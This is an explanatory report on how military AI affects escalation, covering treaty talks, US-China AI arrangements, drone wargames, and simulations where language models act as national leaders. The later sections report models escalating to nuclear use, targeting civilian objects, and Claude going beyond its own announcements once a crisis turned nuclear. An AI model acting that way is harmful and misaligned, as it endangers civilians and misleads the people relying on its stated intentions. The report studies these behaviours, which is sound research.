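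Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then adopt strong rules without facing a veto. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Such a treaty might still discourage exports and make the weapons less respectable. But five NATO members that border Russia decided to leave the mine ban in 2025 because they feared an invasion. Countries in that position would be reluctant to give up munitions that still work when jammed.

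Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons, and it does in the sense that hitting a school is unlawful whether a person or a machine selects the target. But existing law sets no limit that a commander can check before launch, such as a maximum search time. The CCW majority's case is strongest on that point, and a protocol that only restated the duty to spare civilians would add very little.

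### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article *The AI arms race has a new front*.

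Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported his remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

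Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the promise would change little, because "involved" is as vague as "a human decides". China could keep the promise while using any weapon that a person can turn off, and the United States could keep it while using any weapon that a person decides to launch.

The incident channel could be more useful, because officials could use it to ask about a drone that has crossed a boundary or a warning that looks wrong. It would require both governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and each to admit to the other that its own system may have failed.

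## How these arrangements affect the risk of escalation

An incident channel helps only if officials have time to use it before the next strike. Much of the software described so far shortens that time, and critics fear that the software could turn a border clash or a labelling error into a larger war. Others expect the software to calm crises, because leaders who know more and lose fewer people should find it easier to hold back.

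Unwanted escalation can be accidental or inadvertent. Accidental escalation follows from something nobody meant to do, such as shooting down a mislabelled airliner. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts on purpose but the other takes the act more seriously than the first expected.

### Four routes to a wider conflict

| Route | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Less time to verify | Staff check less because targeting is faster; a strike hits the wrong thing; the other side assumes it was deliberate and retaliates |
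| One error in several places | A false track reaches targeting staff, air defenders and national leaders together; all prepare for an attack; the other side reacts to their preparations |
| Automatic systems on both sides | One side's system fires under its rules; the other side's system responds under its own; the exchange grows before anyone steps in |
| Strikes near nuclear forces | A conventional strike hits a warning radar or a nuclear launcher; the victim fears a nuclear attack and raises its alert or fires first |

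Hurried crews sometimes hit the wrong target, but the victim does not always retaliate. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, many Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate, yet about two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. A country with missiles ready to fire and reason to expect another strike might retaliate.

Command posts that rely on the same fused picture share its errors, so agreement among three of them may be no more reliable than a report from one. This is dangerous because the agreement can look like independent confirmation. The false alarm of 1979 spread in this way, and officers ended it by calling the sensor sites. None of the wargames described below gave the same false track to several command posts, so the evidence that shared errors can lead to escalation is mostly historical.

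The best-known test of how automatic systems affect escalation is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), from the American research institute RAND. In the game, the speed of the players' autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, although a rival may not be able to see such a setting. This was one exploratory game, so it is evidence that such escalation can happen but does not show how often.

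*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares interacting weapons with the trading programs in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Unlike trading programs, weapons get used up, since a battery runs out of interceptors and an exploding drone works only once. But a five-second halt in one futures market helped to stop the crash, and opposing armies have no shared authority that could halt their weapons.

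Experts may also pay too little attention to how reliable an AI weapon is. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a simulated confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Whether the briefing described a new AI weapon as more or less accurate had no significant effect on the teams' choices. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams' response depended on whether China seemed to want escalation or the status quo.

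A possible route to nuclear escalation came up in *Algorithmic Stability*, a 2023 CSIS experiment. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a fictional nuclear power against a rival whose moves the organisers had scripted. In the last round, the rival's conventional strikes hit the players' intelligence satellites and main warning radars. Players thought retaliating would increase the risk of conventional strikes on their nuclear forces. CSIS also warns that blinding a rival could trigger an automated system like Russia's Perimeter.

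Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed strategic bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia had other radars, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a nuclear attack. It might have concluded otherwise if the United States had hit the same targets.

Nuclear forces can also seem threatened when nobody has attacked them. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND warned that better analysis of sensor data could convince countries their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them to drastic steps. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail, and that the risk is greatest when several combine. In a crisis, one false track could reach several command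 posts when their staff had the least time to check it.

### How the same technology could calm a crisis

If sensors detect launchers an hour earlier, leaders can use the hour to ask questions. In CSIS's experiment, some players knew how far their rival relied on AI and others did not. In the first round, those who knew chose ten of the mildest responses, mostly diplomacy and intelligence gathering, while the others chose four. Those who knew expected the rival's network to detect a weak signal. Under heavy attack in the last round, players who did not know responded significantly more aggressively, though still without nuclear weapons.

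CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but its experiment does not establish this. Both groups of players faced a rival that used AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI and had no crisis without AI for comparison. The two groups gave similar estimates of nuclear risk, but 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

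Precision can also limit a conflict. A commander who can hit one missile battery does not have to bomb the whole base, which leaves the other side with fewer deaths to avenge. However, a commander who expects little damage may approve more strikes. Weapons that can find and hit a single launcher also threaten mobile nuclear missiles.

### When the lost aircraft has no crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tests whether the presence of a crew explains the different responses.

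In one exercise, seven teams drawn from 28 people with military experience each played an American planning cell. A fictional country had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft, and the teams had 30 minutes to propose a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and three that it had a crew of four. All three teams with the crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were the three assigned the crewed aircraft.

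Participants also discussed the loss of a drone differently from the loss of a crew. One who had lost a drone joked, "Send them a bill for the MQ-1." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 US officers found that they favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone even when the pilot was captured or rescued, so deaths were not the only reason for the difference.

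The best-known real case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a drone worth about $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World (2022) credits the lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is probably right, but the restraint also depended on Trump having time to ask how many people would die in planned strikes on three sites. He said he asked, then called them off ten minutes beforehand.

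UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky, an effect that a single incident cannot reveal. Lin-Greenberg calls this a "moral hazard" in his 2025 book, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Rivals may also shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

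In an invented example, a country flies 20 crewed missions a year, with a 5% chance of losing each aircraft and a 60% chance that a loss leads it to retaliate with strikes. It would carry out 0.6 rounds of strikes a year on average. If it instead flies 200 drone missions, loses 10% of the drones and retaliates for only 5% of the losses, the average rises to one round a year, because it loses 20 times as many aircraft even though each loss is much less likely to lead to strikes.

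Drones may also be worse than crewed aircraft at preventing a crisis. Players in a related game sometimes sent a crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), and RAND's players also suggested that crewed forces may deter better. It is unclear whether Chinese or Russian officers would react to a lost drone as Americans did. The argument also covers only the side that loses the drone. If the drone kills soldiers before it is lost, their country has a reason to retaliate.

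### Language models as crisis advisers

Officers already use language models to search documents, and companies are building tools that draft military plans. Researchers have put such models in charge of invented countries to test how they act. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), each of five models ran eight countries for 14 simulated days. The models picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

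Newer models have done much the same in longer games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear leaders in 21 crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, and the other two did so more often. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew about the change. Two such accidents turned GPT-5.2's already drastic moves into all-out nuclear war.

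Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use than Payne's study did. They put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but used them in fewer than 2%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per answer. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its choices would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's study. The rest may come from the task, since Payne's models were trying to win a long contest and Jensen's were answering one multiple-choice question at a time.

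The models' answers were also unstable, which an officer who asked only once would not know. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Small changes to the set-up can shift the results in either direction. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model. They lowered its "temperature", which controls how random the output is, and separately told it to think about de-escalation before acting. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) framed a dispute over Greenland around coercion. Each row below uses its own measure, so the rows are not comparable.

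| Change | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | Elbaum and Panter | Average escalation score of 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | Elbaum and Panter | Average escalation score of 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Framing around coercion | *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* | Escalation rate of 10.7% | 28.6% |
| Scenarios with a deadline | Payne, GPT-5.2 only | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games | 100% |
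| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear threat or use in 10% of answers | 31% |

Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same invented crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their changes are easy to make and worth trying for anyone writing instructions for such a tool. But they tested one model with ten runs per change, and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals. Lower temperature mainly makes answers more repeatable, which does not guarantee restraint. In Jensen's crisis scenarios, the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

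Limits on civilian harm may also weaken as a crisis goes on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations with three models. All three selected civilian objects as targets, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A commander could counter this rise with a casualty limit that the software cannot change.

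### What the simulations leave out

In most of these experiments the model acts as the leader, but in a real headquarters it would more likely summarise reports or suggest options to people who can ignore it. A more useful experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and compare what they order. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how people and models interact, but have no human answers to their own scenarios.

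Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the later GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The simulated players also agreed with each other too easily. In one of Lin-Greenberg's human teams, by contrast, an officer argued repeatedly against using force immediately, and his teammates overruled him.

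Nobody dies in a human wargame, and Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks than they would in a real crisis. Wargames are more useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is.

### An invented crisis

Countries A and B both have nuclear weapons and are in a stand-off over their border. At 06:00, A's fused picture shows six missile launchers leaving a garrison in B. All six labels are correct. But A's staff don't know that B is hiding the launchers because it fears an attack on the garrison, or that two of them carry nuclear missiles.

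At 06:05, A asks B over a hotline what is happening. B replies at 06:21 that it is dispersing its forces and will treat a strike on them as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. A's weapons take ten minutes to reach their targets. If each strike needs approval, one officer starts reviewing launchers at 06:10 and spends four minutes on each. If strikes are pre-authorised, a commander has already permitted attacks on any launcher of this model near the border until noon, and a crew launches six munitions at 06:10.

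| Time | Approval of each strike | Pre-authorisation | Where somebody could catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening before | Commander decides which targets need higher approval | Commander writes the permission | Commander could exclude models that can carry nuclear missiles |
| 06:00 | Staff see six launchers | Staff see six launchers | Staff could check where the launchers are going and whether crews are preparing to fire |
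| 06:10 | Officer opens the first file | Crew launches six munitions | Officer could wait for B's reply; crew could question the order |
| 06:14 to 06:18 | Officer approves two strikes | All six munitions are in flight | Operators could recall the weapons if they have a link |
| 06:20 | No weapon has landed | Six munitions hit | Only the approval process still has time |
| 06:21 | B's reply arrives with two weapons in flight | B's reply arrives a minute late | Officer could stop the other four strikes and try to recall the first two |

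Approving each strike works better here because it is slower. The officer's closer look does not help, because an officer who checks whether each of the six vehicles is a launcher will correctly find that it is and approve every strike. The mistake is about why the launchers are moving and what they carry, and a photograph of a truck may not show either.

The evening before the strikes, the commander had hours to think and the best chance to prevent them. A permission that excluded this model would have protected all six launchers. So careful pre-authorisation can be safer than hurried approval of each target.

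The delay could also be dangerous. If B had really meant to fire at 06:21, the munitions would have destroyed the launchers at 06:20, while the first individually approved weapon would have landed at 06:24. With individual approval, A would have had to rely on its air defences and shelters.

### Measures that add time or communication

Independent confirmation helps most when the second source provides a different kind of information. If a camera has identified vehicles as missile launchers, a second camera can only confirm that, whereas an intercepted order might reveal why they are moving. Confirmation takes time, and an enemy can jam the second source, so commanders need a rule for what to do when none arrives. Holding fire is sensible if the target may carry nuclear missiles, but much harder to justify if a conventional launcher is already firing at a city.

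**Limits on pre-authorisation** can cover the number of strikes as well as the area, time and type of target. If A's crew had to seek new permission after two strikes, B would lose two launchers instead of six before its reply arrived. But if two of the six launchers were nuclear, two strikes at random would still have a 60% chance of hitting at least one. Excluding targets that may be nuclear is therefore more valuable than capping the number of strikes, although it gives an enemy a reason to use launchers of that type for conventional attacks too.

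**Keeping nuclear and conventional systems apart**, with separate bases, vehicles and warning satellites, would remove much of this ambiguity. Governments resist this because duplicate equipment is expensive, separate nuclear launchers are easier to find, and uncertainty about what a launcher carries may deter an attack. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

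Separation is easier to verify than promises about software, because satellites can at least photograph bases and vehicles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. CSIS proposes rules on attacking the parts of a nuclear rival's network that process information and support decisions. A ban on attacking warning radars and satellites would be a simpler start, since a country would know if somebody had destroyed its radar.

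Some experimental evidence supports **hotlines**. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. War broke out in 65% of games without communication and 42.5% of games with a public message channel. Nearly all the wars began in the first round, before either side could read a message, so the prospect of talking seems to have mattered more than the messages themselves. Chupilkin cautions against applying the results directly to states.

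A message can also be a lie. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. In the invented crisis, B would send the same reassuring reply whether or not it was about to fire, so A would still need its own evidence.

Governments may not answer calls during a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 will need officials on duty who can answer within minutes and get a strike paused while they find out what happened.
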